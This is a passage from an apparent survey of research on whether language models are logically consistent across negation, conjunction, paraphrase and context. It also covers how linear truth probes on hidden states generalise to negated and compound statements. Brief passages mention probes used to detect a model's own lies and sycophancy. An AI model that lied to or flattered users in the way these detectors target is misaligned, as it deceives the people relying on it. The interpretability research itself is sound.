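| p(Y or Z) = p(not X) | 0.060 (−0.050) | 0.106 (−0.063) |
| p(X) is the same in yes/no and multiple-choice form | 0.091 | 0.131 |

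Because Y and Z can't both apply, the fourth requirement is the usual rule for "or" with nothing subtracted, and these questions don't test "and".

Qwen's largest negation errors were on the entailment label. It gave an average probability of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment", which add up to only 0.53. Across all labels, it answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model wrote out its probabilities instead, the average error fell to 0.122, and it answered "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in 10. About 70% of these written probabilities were either 0.05 or 0.95, so errors were rare but large.

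Since exactly one of the three labels applies, the direct questions must average 1/3, and the negated and "either Y or Z" questions 2/3, whatever the right answers are. Jev averaged 0.380 on the direct questions, so its scores for the three labels add up to 1.14. Its average on the negated questions was almost exactly right. Qwen's averages were too low on all three kinds, by 0.095 on direct questions, 0.169 on negated ones and 0.232 on "either" ones. Qwen therefore has trouble mainly with statements that cover two of the three possibilities, whether or not they contain "not". The 0.232 is probably somewhat inflated, because Qwen often put much of its probability on words other than "yes" and "no" on those questions.

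A system whose scores lie near 0 and 1 can look more consistent because such scores leave little room for error. Jev's answers were slightly further from 0.5 than Qwen's. To control for this, the researchers compared only pairs in which the two systems' scores for the direct statement were within 0.10 of each other. In these 253 pairs, Jev's negation error was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, a gap as large as in the full set. Jev's error fell from 0.142 on its least certain answers to 0.018 on its most certain ones, whereas Qwen's hardly changed (0.296 and 0.272). Qwen often gave a score near 0 to the statement that a label applied, but also gave a low score to the statement that it did not apply.

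Jev's own errors are about five times as large as random variation between repeated calls would produce. Some of them may come from wording. Li and colleagues used one phrasing for each kind of question, and Jev's scores for "not X" and "either Y or Z", which mean the same thing here, differ by about as much as its negation error. Stronger models may also do much better than Qwen. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its complement are almost perfectly consistent.

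### Consistency without commitment

A model can also score well by affirming nothing, as Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, demonstrate. They gave models a set of premises and asked, in separate queries, whether a conclusion A follows from them and whether "not A" follows. Writing p(A) and p(not A) for the probabilities of "yes", they define the violation as

$$\max(0,\; p(A) + p(\text{not } A) - 1).$$

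There is a good reason not to penalize sums below 1. Premises can leave a question open. From "All cats are mammals" and "Tom is a mammal", neither "Tom is a cat" nor "Tom is not a cat" follows, so "no" is the right answer to both queries. In this respect the two queries resemble "hot" and "cold" more than a statement and its negation. But the formula also gives a perfect score to a model that answers "no" to everything. Mohammad and Hasan therefore report a second number, the *commitment score*, which is just p(A) + p(not A). Some invented scores show how the measures behave:

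| p(A) | p(not A) | Violation | Commitment | Distance of the sum from 1 | Difference between the scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The first row does better than the second on violation alone, although the second gives a clear and nearly consistent answer. The commitment score reveals the first row's weakness, but it can't distinguish the third row from the fourth, even though only the fourth favors one side. Distinguishing them requires the difference between the two scores. Mohammad and Hasan use this difference in a separate rule, which counts a model as deciding only if one score is at least 0.60 and exceeds the other by at least 0.10.

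They tested small open models on 204 problems from FOLIO, a set of logic exercises in which the right answer is "true", "false" or "uncertain":

| Model | Mean violation | Mean commitment | Problems decided | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.698 | 1.698 | 79.4% | 34.3% |
| Phi-2 | 0.195 | 1.164 | 41.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.166 | 0.674 | 30.9% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.131 | 0.529 | 39.6% | 34.4% |
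| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.025 | 0.115 | 7.4% | 38.2% |

Qwen2.5 3B has by far the lowest violation, but it decided only about 15 of the 204 problems. It left more than 90% undecided whatever the right answer was, so it wasn't distinguishing the open problems from the others. TinyLlama, by contrast, affirmed so often that it violated the formula on every problem.

Mohammad and Hasan conclude that models trade off coherence against commitment. Much of this trade-off follows from the definitions, because the violation is the amount by which commitment exceeds 1. A model can be both decisive and consistent, as in the last row of invented scores. The models they tested are also tiny by current standards, so the study is more useful as a warning about the measure than as evidence about today's systems.

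Training can also make scores consistent but uninformative. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) penalized models for the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from their inconsistent scores. Training on this penalty cut the profit available from negation pairs about a hundredfold, but half of the runs ended with uninformative scores. Adding a term for calibration, which rewards scores that match how often statements are true, solved this problem without reducing accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model instead became almost perfectly consistent while being almost fully confident on most items. Such a model can still be wrong, so rewarding confidence doesn't remove the need to check accuracy.

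### Statements joined by "and" and "or"

Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, tested models on facts combined with logical operators and found them inconsistent, especially on complex combinations. Newer models soon made such tests too easy. According to Chen and colleagues (2026), GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast exceed 95% accuracy on the earlier datasets, including this one. Those datasets contain few logical rules and mostly short chains of reasoning. They also depend on human writing or existing collections, which makes harder versions expensive to produce. Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, *LogiConBench*, generates its problems automatically:

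1. The program starts with a simple statement p, adds "not p", "p and q" and "p or q", and records how these are related. For example, "p and q" implies p, and p contradicts "not p". Repeating this step with the new statements produces a large network.
2. It picks two to five statements that lie close together and finds a short path connecting them.
3. It tries "true" and "false" for each statement along the path and keeps the assignments that break none of the recorded relations. For p and "p or q", three of the four assignments survive. The excluded one makes p true and "p or q" false.
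4. It rewrites the formulas in equivalent forms and turns them into English, using templates and random dictionary words.

In one task, the model sees a single assignment and must decide whether it leads to a contradiction. In another, it must list every consistent assignment, and the answer counts only if the whole list is right. These are GPT-5's results when the prompt included three solved examples with their reasoning:

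| Number of statements | Checking one assignment | Listing all consistent assignments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 93.2% | 41.3% |
| 3 | 92.4% | 50.5% |
| 4 | 93.0% | 29.9% |
| 5 | 89.7% | 15.5% |

The last column averages 34%, the best result among the 14 models tested. Most of the other models almost never produced a complete list.

The low score for two statements is surprising, because a model that judges each of the four possible assignments correctly 93% of the time should get all four right about 75% of the time if its errors are independent. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the gap. In the version submitted for review, Chen and colleagues work through an example with eight assignments and label two wrongly. They accept one in which p is true and "p or not u" is false, which is impossible, and reject one that is possible. Such mistakes can't be very common in the data,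 or the scores for checking would be lower, but a single one makes a perfect list count as a failure. Some of the accuracies reported for a harder variant also exceed 100%. The 34% score is therefore weak evidence of a limit on models' logical ability. The newest models tested also date from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

*LogiConBench* puts all the statements into one prompt, so it measures how well a model reasons about consistency. A model could be good at this and still contradict itself from one conversation to the next. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* introduces a benchmark for this second problem, in which a model affirms the premises in separate queries and then denies what follows from them, as Macaw did in its answers about magpies. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* covers 18 models and 493 sets of linked questions. Models sometimes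 accepted "if A then B" but rejected the logically equivalent "if not B then not A". GPT-4.1 did best, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, so consistency across queries doesn't simply rise with general ability. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did help, but it also led to more logical failures of another kind.

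Conditional statements are another test of composition. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes to score statements of the form "Given x, P" in 12 models. The probes' scores for "true", "false" and "neither" add up to 1. They treat "Given x, P" as neither true nor false when x is false, and as having the truth value of P when x is true. So "Given x, P" can't have a higher score for "true" than P, much as "A and B" can't be more probable than A.

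In every model and subject area, at most 0.21% of the pairs met all the constraints of this kind exactly, but most pairs came close. The smallest adjustment that would make the scores consistent was typically 0.015 per score for statements about cities, 0.052 for medical statements and 0.062 for word definitions. Pairs can come this close and still fail because the constraints allow very little error when a model is nearly certain of both x and P. The probe may also partly explain the closeness, since Dies and colleagues trained it on conditionals labeled according to the same account.

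### Different wordings and contexts

According to Dragonevskiy, Elazar and colleagues developed training penalties for inconsistency between paraphrases in 2021. Dragonevskiy also proposes a reason why ordinary training leaves such inconsistency in place.

Suppose half of the authors in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it wrote 70% of the text in one style and 30% of the text in another. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in the first style and 0.3 in the second. A bettor could buy a bet on the claim at 0.3, sell it at 0.7 and gain 0.4 whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not remove this inconsistency, because the two probabilities are the best possible predictions of the text.

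Dragonevskiy accepts the objection that the model is doing nothing wrong, since style is evidence about what an author will say, but points out that a user's choice of wording is no evidence about the fact. A model that fails a paraphrase test may therefore represent the content of the sentence well and be predicting what a certain kind of author would write. The argument covers only training to predict text, and post-training could reduce the effect of style.

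Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, asked whether stable answers are more often correct. They kept the question's wording and put a neutral sentence on the same topic in front of it. For example, they added "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers with such additions and 30 without, and measured how much the distribution of answers shifted. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over 16 models, for telling correct answers from incorrect ones by their stability. The other two columns use agreement between answers to paraphrases and agreement between answers when the same question is repeated.

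| Benchmark | Neutral sentence added | Paraphrased | Repeated unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| FActScore (facts in long answers) | 0.873 | 0.828 | 0.858 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.778 | 0.812 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.773 | 0.792 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.634 | 0.643 |
| MMLU high school statistics | 0.597 | 0.547 | 0.577 |

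Stable answers were more often correct on every benchmark, though only slightly so on the statistics questions. Wu and colleagues found that models answered a sizable group of those questions wrongly whatever sentence came first, perhaps because of shared misconceptions, and a stability test can't detect such errors.

Paraphrasing did worse than repeating the question unchanged on all six benchmarks, probably because another language model often writes the paraphrases and sometimes changes the meaning by accident. The correct answer may then change too, so a model that answers both versions correctly looks inconsistent. Adding a sentence avoids this problem, but it tests whether a model can ignore distractions more than whether it can tell that two sentences mean the same thing.

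### Neighboring facts and resistance to pressure

A model that answers a question correctly every time can still fail when the context is misleading. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. One question asked for the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model reliably named Marcelo Viana until the context showed other participants in a discussion agreeing on Jacob Palis.

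The researchers suspected that an answer is harder to dislodge when the model also knows related facts, such as other details of Viana's career. For each question they wrote about eight neighboring ones and combined the results into a score:

$$S = f_{\text{target}} \times (f_1 f_2 \cdots f_m)^{1/m}$$

Here f is the share of attempts in which the model answers a question correctly. If the model always gets the main question right and answers three neighbors correctly in 100%, 90% and 40% of attempts, the score is the cube root of 1 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.71.

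They then compared the top and bottom 35% of facts by this score, using only facts that the model had answered correctly every time. When other participants in a discussion pushed a wrong answer or talked about a misleading alternative, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell by 16.0% on the top group and 25.7% on the bottom group. For a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering, accuracy fell by 11.3% and 22.6%. The gap between the groups did not clearly shrink as models grew from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Asking a model to reconsider its answer reduced the drop in accuracy in nearly every case. Step-by-step reasoning was less reliable and increased Qwen2.5's drop on the bottom group to 31.6%.

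This result supports the idea that isolated knowledge is fragile, but the score doesn't test logical consistency. It requires an answer key, and a model whose wrong answers were all consistent with each other would score zero. The score may largely reflect how familiar the model is with a topic.

Dies and colleagues come closer to a test that doesn't need known answers, although they used labeled statements to train their probes. They call a belief P stable if the score of "Given x, P" stays high for most statements x that the model doesn't reject. If the model accepts "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its first belief may be less stable than its score alone suggests. They paired beliefs with nearly equal scores but different stability and challenged the model three times on each. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model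 and subject area, but the differences were small, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11. Resistance to challenges is also not always good, since a model that keeps a false belief despite good evidence would count as highly stable.

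## Truth probes on negated statements

A probe that reads truth from a model's hidden states should score "Paris is in France" high and "Paris is not in France" low. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). On most of their negated test sets, the probes did worse than guessing.

### Reversed verdicts

They rebuilt a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had introduced earlier the same year, a small neural network that learns from statements labeled true or false. Its input came from LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. The statements covered animals, cities, capitals, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Levinstein and Herrmann trained each probe on all topics but one and tested it on the remaining topic. They then tested the same probes on negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".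 These are the accuracies for scientific facts:

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with other negations in the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

Results were similar for statements about companies. Accuracy was 72% to 77% on the originals, 43% to 56% on their negations, and 57% to 63% after training that included negated facts.

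About half of the negated statements were true, so a probe with no information about them would be right about half the time, as would a probe that called every sentence containing "not" false. For its accuracy to be 37%, a probe must accept a larger share of the false statements than of the true ones. With 100 of each, it might accept 63 false statements and 37 true ones, and reversing all its outputs would raise its accuracy to 63%. *Represented but misread* makes the same argument about models' answers. A bias toward one answer shifts all the scores alike, so it can't reverse their order.

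The probes had therefore picked up something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. One candidate, shown in the earlier table of Paris sentences, is whether the terms belong together. This can't fully explain the result, because a probe that detected only this property, as accurately as before, would have scored about 18% on the negated facts.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. The last column of the table seems to support this, since even training on negations barely helped. But that training added only 550 negated statements, all about companies, to about 16,000 affirmative ones. The training data also included the affirmative version of every test statement. A probe that had learned to label "The earth orbits the sun" true would tend to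 label "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" true as well if it gave little weight to the "n't".

### A general direction and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversal with two directions instead of one. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let the polarity p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their account then describes the hidden state, apart from random scatter, as

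$$h = m + t\,G + t\,p\,P,$$

where m is the average hidden state and G and P are fixed vectors. G is the *general* truth direction, because true statements lie further along it than false ones whatever their polarity. P is a truth direction that flips. Among affirmative statements the true ones lie further along it, and among negated statements the false ones do.

| Sentence | t | p | t × p | Hidden state |
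| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | m + G + P |
| Paris is in Germany | −1 | +1 | −1 | m − G − P |
| Paris is not in Germany | +1 | −1 | −1 | m + G − P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | m − G + P |

The product t × p is +1 exactly when the city is in the country. So for sentences like these, P encodes whether the two match. It does not encode polarity itself, although some papers call it the polarity direction.

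Now suppose a probe sees only the two affirmative sentences. The difference between their hidden states is 2(G + P), so a probe built on this difference points along G + P. The two negated sentences differ by 2(G − P). To see how the probe scores them, multiply the two directions:

$$(G+P)\cdot(G-P) = |G|^2 - G\cdot P + P\cdot G - |P|^2 = |G|^2 - |P|^2.$$

The middle terms cancel, so the result doesn't depend on the angle between G and P. If G is longer than P, the probe ranks negated statements correctly. If they are equally long, it performs at chance, and if P is longer, it ranks them in reverse.

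For example, suppose m is zero and the hidden states have two entries. In the first case, G = (1, 0) and P = (0, 2), so the probe points along (1, 2). In the second case, G = (2, 0) and P = (0, 1), so it points along (2, 1).

| Sentence | Truth | Probe's score, P longer | Probe's score, G longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | true | 5 | 5 |
| Paris is in Germany | false | −5 | −5 |
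| Paris is not in Germany | true | −3 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France | false | 3 | −3 |

The two probes are indistinguishable on affirmative statements, but a negation consistency test distinguishes them without any labels. When scores are converted to the range from 0 to 1, a statement's score and its negation's score should sum to 1. The first probe gives "Paris is in France" 0.99 and its negation 0.95, for a sum of 1.94. The second gives 0.99 and 0.05, for a sum of 1.04.

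A real model can resemble the first case. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (July 2026) measured the affirmative and negated truth directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a cosine similarity of −0.415, so they point more than 90 degrees apart. If G and P are perpendicular, P is about 1.6 times as long as G. An axis fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements about new facts but only 0.079 on negated ones, meaning that it scored a random false negated statement above a random true one 92% of the time. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the same negated statements.

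### How to isolate the general direction

P cancels out when the training data contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. True statements then average m + G and false ones m − G, so the difference is 2G. With Levinstein and Herrmann's 3% of negations, the same calculation gives a direction of about G + 0.93P, which is close to G + P. Their probe was a neural network, not a simple difference of averages, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it may explain why adding so few negations helped so little.

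Bürger and colleagues' own method is called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the steps as follows:

1. Collect hidden states for statements labeled by truth and by polarity, and subtract their average.
2. Use least squares to find the direction that best predicts the truth labels.
3. Use logistic regression to find a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements.
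4. Reduce each hidden state to two numbers, its positions along these two directions, and fit a final classifier to them.

The classifier takes a weighted sum of the two numbers, so polarity can only move the threshold between "true" and "false". Moving the threshold helps if the word "not" shifts the hidden states of true and false statements by the same amount. The formula above leaves out such a shift. The shift wouldn't change how negated statements rank against each other, but it could put all of them on the same side of a threshold set for affirmative statements.

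Bürger and colleagues report that TTPD was about 94% accurate both at classifying factual statements and at detecting a model's own lies in 52 realistic scenarios. They called the two-dimensional pattern universal because they found it in Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark had already tested a simpler remedy, adding negated statements to the training data. Probes trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities generalized better than probes trained on the affirmative statements alone, mostly because they did much better on negated statements about Spanish–English translations. (The accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 mentioned earlier come from this test.) These probes had seen "not" only in sentences about cities, so they had learned something about negation that carries over to another topic.

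This is far better than Levinstein and Herrmann's 53% to 60%. The balance of the training data is one likely reason. Marks and Tegmark also used simpler statements, linear probes and hidden states from earlier in the network, which may account for part of the gap. They considered some of the older test statements confusing, and the set does include odd ones, such as "Rome is the name of a country".

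### Association first, truth later

Marks and Tegmark, writing before Bürger and colleagues, also proposed an explanation that fits the formula well. They suggested that a model may represent both truth and "close association", which is much the same as belonging together. If association dominates the hidden states, the direction from false to true statements should be opposite for affirmative and negated statements. If truth dominates, the two directions should be the same, and if truth and association are both prominent, they should be roughly perpendicular.

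All three patterns appeared in a single model, Llama 2 13B. In its early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions then became perpendicular, and they aligned in later layers. In the formula, P starts out longer than G and ends up shorter.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, put numbers on this change. They trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onward, the probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, however, the AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and only in the middle layers did the probes transfer well. The researchers also measured how much of the variation related to truth lies along each direction:

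| Layer | Share along G | Share along P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| middle layers | larger | smaller |

Bürger and colleagues examined this model family at layer 12, where the two shares are equal. Poulis and colleagues therefore see the two-dimensional pattern as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. Their objection to the word "universal" is fair, but the formula still holds, with the lengths of G and P changing from layer to layer.

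They also say, misleadingly, that the early probes mainly capture polarity. These probes capture the product of truth and polarity, t × p. All the training sentences were affirmative, so a probe that captured only polarity could not have told the true ones from the false ones.

A model could judge "Paris is not in France" by first retrieving whether Paris and France belong together and then reversing the result because of the "not". The association, t × p, would then be an intermediate result, and multiplying it by p gives the truth value t, since p × p is always 1. The layer measurements are consistent with this order, but they don't show that the model uses the direction P to produce G.

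The likelihood of the text is another candidate for P. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B considers "France" the most probable country, although this makes the sentence false. Across the datasets in *The Geometry of Truth*, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that the model gives it reverses with negation:

| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negated statements |
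| --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.95 | −0.89 |

To test whether probability could explain their results, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on texts without factual claims that ended in either the most likely word or the 100th most likely one. These probes did well on affirmative translations but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. A direction that tracks probable text therefore behaves much like P. Probes that work on both affirmative and negated statements must rely on something other than probability.

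### Is the general direction a basic feature?

The *exclusive-or* (XOR) of two yes/no properties holds when exactly one of them does. "Belonging together" is the exclusive-or of "true" and "negated", because it holds for true statements that are not negated and for negated statements that are false.

A linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or. Suppose the hidden state encoded only truth t and polarity p, along separate directions G and Q, so that h = m + tG + pQ. A probe trained on affirmative statements would point along G and rank negated statements correctly. The observed reversals require h to contain a further term that depends on t × p, which the model must compute.

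Models may do this because association is useful to them, as in the account above. Alternatively, they may encode exclusive-ors of many pairs of features, including pairs with no obvious use, a possibility that Samuel Marks has also explored. The second explanation is more worrying for anyone who relies on a probe, because it suggests that other properties of a text could reverse the probe just as negation does.

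For example, let f be +1 for English and −1 for French, and suppose the hidden state contains a term t × f × F. Training a probe on English statements of both polarities avoids the problem with P, but the probe then points along G + F. French statements separate along G − F, so the earlier calculation applies again with F in place of P. The direction that looks general in English would then be the sum of a more general truth direction and one that works only in English. This example is hypothetical, but it shows that G could also be a mixture, even if it works perfectly on both affirmative and negated statements.

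The formula could produce a direction that works on both affirmative and negated statements even if the model had no single feature for truth. If one direction separates true from false affirmative statements, and another of equal length does the same for negated statements, their average will separate both kinds to some extent unless the two directions are exactly opposite. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two directions are about 115 degrees apart, so the direction halfway between them is about 57 degrees from each. Geometry therefore nearly guarantees that a shared direction exists.

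Tests on other kinds of sentences provide stronger evidence. Bürger and colleagues report that the general direction works for a wide variety of statements, and its success on lies supports this, since those texts differ a lot from the training sentences. A mixture that depended on the topic or on a fixed sentence pattern would probably have failed there. But each test rules out dependence only on the properties it varies, and nobody can vary them all. Levinstein and Herrmann had a similar worry in 2023. They expected more negations in the training data to produce better probes, but doubted that those probes would work on the next unfamiliar kind of sentence.

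### Is the model or the probe at fault?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that less capable models don't represent truth consistently across negation, and that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were not the problem. Bao, Zhang and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on the negations of those statements. They repeated this for six topics and eight Llama models, and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

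| Model | Successful topics, base version | Successful topics, post-trained version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

More capable models did better, and from the post-trained Llama 2 13B onward the kind of probe made almost no difference. To check whether the patterns came from the probes rather than the model, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. Probes for statements about animals then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes with the trained weights.

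An AUROC of 0.51 counts as a success, which is a very low bar. If the scores of true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to an accuracy of only about 54%. Bao and colleagues describe one topic for Mistral 7B as barely generalizing. An AUROC of 0.49, which is close to guessing, also counts the same as the 0.079 measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is an almost perfect reversal. In terms of the formula, the criterion is only that G is longer than P.

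The answer to that question depends on the layer. Bao and colleagues picked one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 12 or 13. Poulis and colleagues found that G and P were about equally strong at layer 12 of the post-trained version, so one would expect a mixed result there, such as four topics out of six. They also found that statements about cities transfer well a few layers later. Some of the failures that Bao and colleagues attribute to weaker models may therefore come from probing too early a layer.

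A failed transfer also doesn't show that a model lacks a general truth direction, since training a probe on affirmative statements doesn't favor G over G + P. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result for different types of truth. Probes trained on factual statements failed to detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and probes trained on sycophancy failed on facts, but training on all the types together produced a direction that worked for all of them. Similarly, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fails completely by Bao and colleagues' criterion, but it has a direction with an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements.

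Each side is partly right. The relative strength of G and P depends on the model, and fitting a probe to affirmative statements alone cannot reveal it, whatever the method. The training data then determines whether P misleads the probe. Bao and colleagues left TTPD out of their comparison partly because they expected it to offer little advantage in capable models, where the affirmative and general directions move closer together. That seems reasonable for Llama 3.1 70B, but for smaller models the results above favor training on both affirmative and negated statements.

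### The effect of post-training

The base version of Llama 3.1 70B failed on one topic and the post-trained version on none, so post-training may change how well a probe transfers.

Post-training can also correct a model's answers to negated statements, as described earlier. *Represented but misread* (November 2026) traced this improvement to weights in the middle layers. Swapping hidden states between the base and post-trained versions showed that, from the middle layers onward, the improvement came from the positions after the statement. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested. Post-training therefore seems to change how a model uses its representation of a negated statement more than it changes the representation itself.

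The probes in this study detected truth almost perfectly, even in base models that answered poorly. These results are not directly comparable with those of Bao and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues, because this study probed the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to give its answer, while they probed the end of the statement.

All of these results come from open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, because outside researchers can't read the hidden states of closed ones. If the trend in Bao and colleagues' table continues, probes trained on affirmative statements should transfer to simple negations in today's strongest models, at least in the right layers.

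## Truth probes on compound statements and in context

A probe reads "The salmon is a fish and the eagle is a mammal" at a single token, usually the last. According to Bao and colleagues, the model must by then have judged each half, recognized what "and" requires, and combined the two judgments. It therefore has to carry its judgment about the salmon from the middle of the sentence to the end.

Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on simple statements, both affirmative and negated, and applied them to affirmative statements joined by "and" or "or". The training data covered every fact in the test, so only the combination was new. In Llama 3.1 8B, all four probes had AUROCs above 0.5 on both kinds of compound. On three of the six topics (animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish–English translations), the probes did noticeably worse with "or" than with "and", and Bao and colleagues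 suggest that "or" may be harder for the model. Probes generally did better on more capable models, as they had with negation.

### Good rankings from a probe that ignores the connective

An AUROC above 0.5 is weak evidence that the model has combined anything. Suppose the four combinations of true and false halves are equally common, and a probe takes no account of whether the sentence contains "and" or "or". It could still reach these AUROCs:

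| What the probe's score depends on | AUROC on "A and B" | AUROC on "A or B" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The average of both halves | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The last half only | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Whether either half is false | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The last row resembles the pattern on those three topics. "A and B" is true exactly when neither half is false, so a probe that reacts to any false half ranks conjunctions perfectly. But "A or B" can be true with a false half, and the probe then scores it as low as a false sentence. The weaker results on "or" may therefore come from what the probes learned on simple statements rather than from a failure of the model to handle "or".

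A perfect ranking doesn't establish compositional consistency either. Here is the averaging probe again, with a score of 0.9 for each true half and 0.1 for each false one:

| A | B | Average | Allowed for "A and B" | Allowed for "A or B" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | true | 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.9 to 1 |
| true | false | 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| false | true | 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 |
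| false | false | 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Every true compound scores higher than every false one, but in the two middle rows the average is far outside both allowed ranges. The upper bound on "A and B" is the smaller of p(A) and p(B), so the average exceeds it whenever the two differ. A test that checked only the rule p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) would not detect these errors. The probe always satisfies that rule because it gives both compounds half of p(A) + p(B).

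A more demanding test would replace "and" with "or" in the same sentence. If one half is true and the other false, the probe's score should rise from near 0 to near 1, and a probe that ignores the connective can't produce that change.

### Hypotheses that follow a premise

One sentence can also bear on another without any connective. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how a probe's score for one sentence, the hypothesis, changes when a premise comes before it. They used two kinds of material:

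- Descriptions of pictures that the model can't see. The premise "Four children are playing in some water" supports the hypothesis "The children are wet".
- School science questions. The premises are relevant facts, such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", and the hypothesis is a right or wrong answer to the question.

Each premise and hypothesis ends with "is correct" or "is incorrect", and the probe reads the hypothesis at that final word. The researchers affirmed the premise, negated it, replaced it with an unrelated sentence, replaced its letters with random ones, or left it out. The table gives average scores for a logistic regression probe trained on examples with affirmed premises, at the layer where the probe was most accurate.

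| Material and model | Supported, premise affirmed | Supported, premise negated | No premise | Contradicted, premise negated | Contradicted, premise affirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science, Llama 2 7B | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Science, Llama 2 13B | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Pictures, Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Pictures, Llama 2 13B | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

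Affirmed premises have the expected effect, but negated premises do not, at least when they describe pictures. When the text calls the description "Four children are playing in some water" incorrect, hypotheses such as "The children are wet" still score above 0.8 on average. The premise's words may affect the score more than whether the text affirms them. The way people use "incorrect" could also contribute, because a description can be wrong in one detail (there might be five children) and still suggest that the children are wet.

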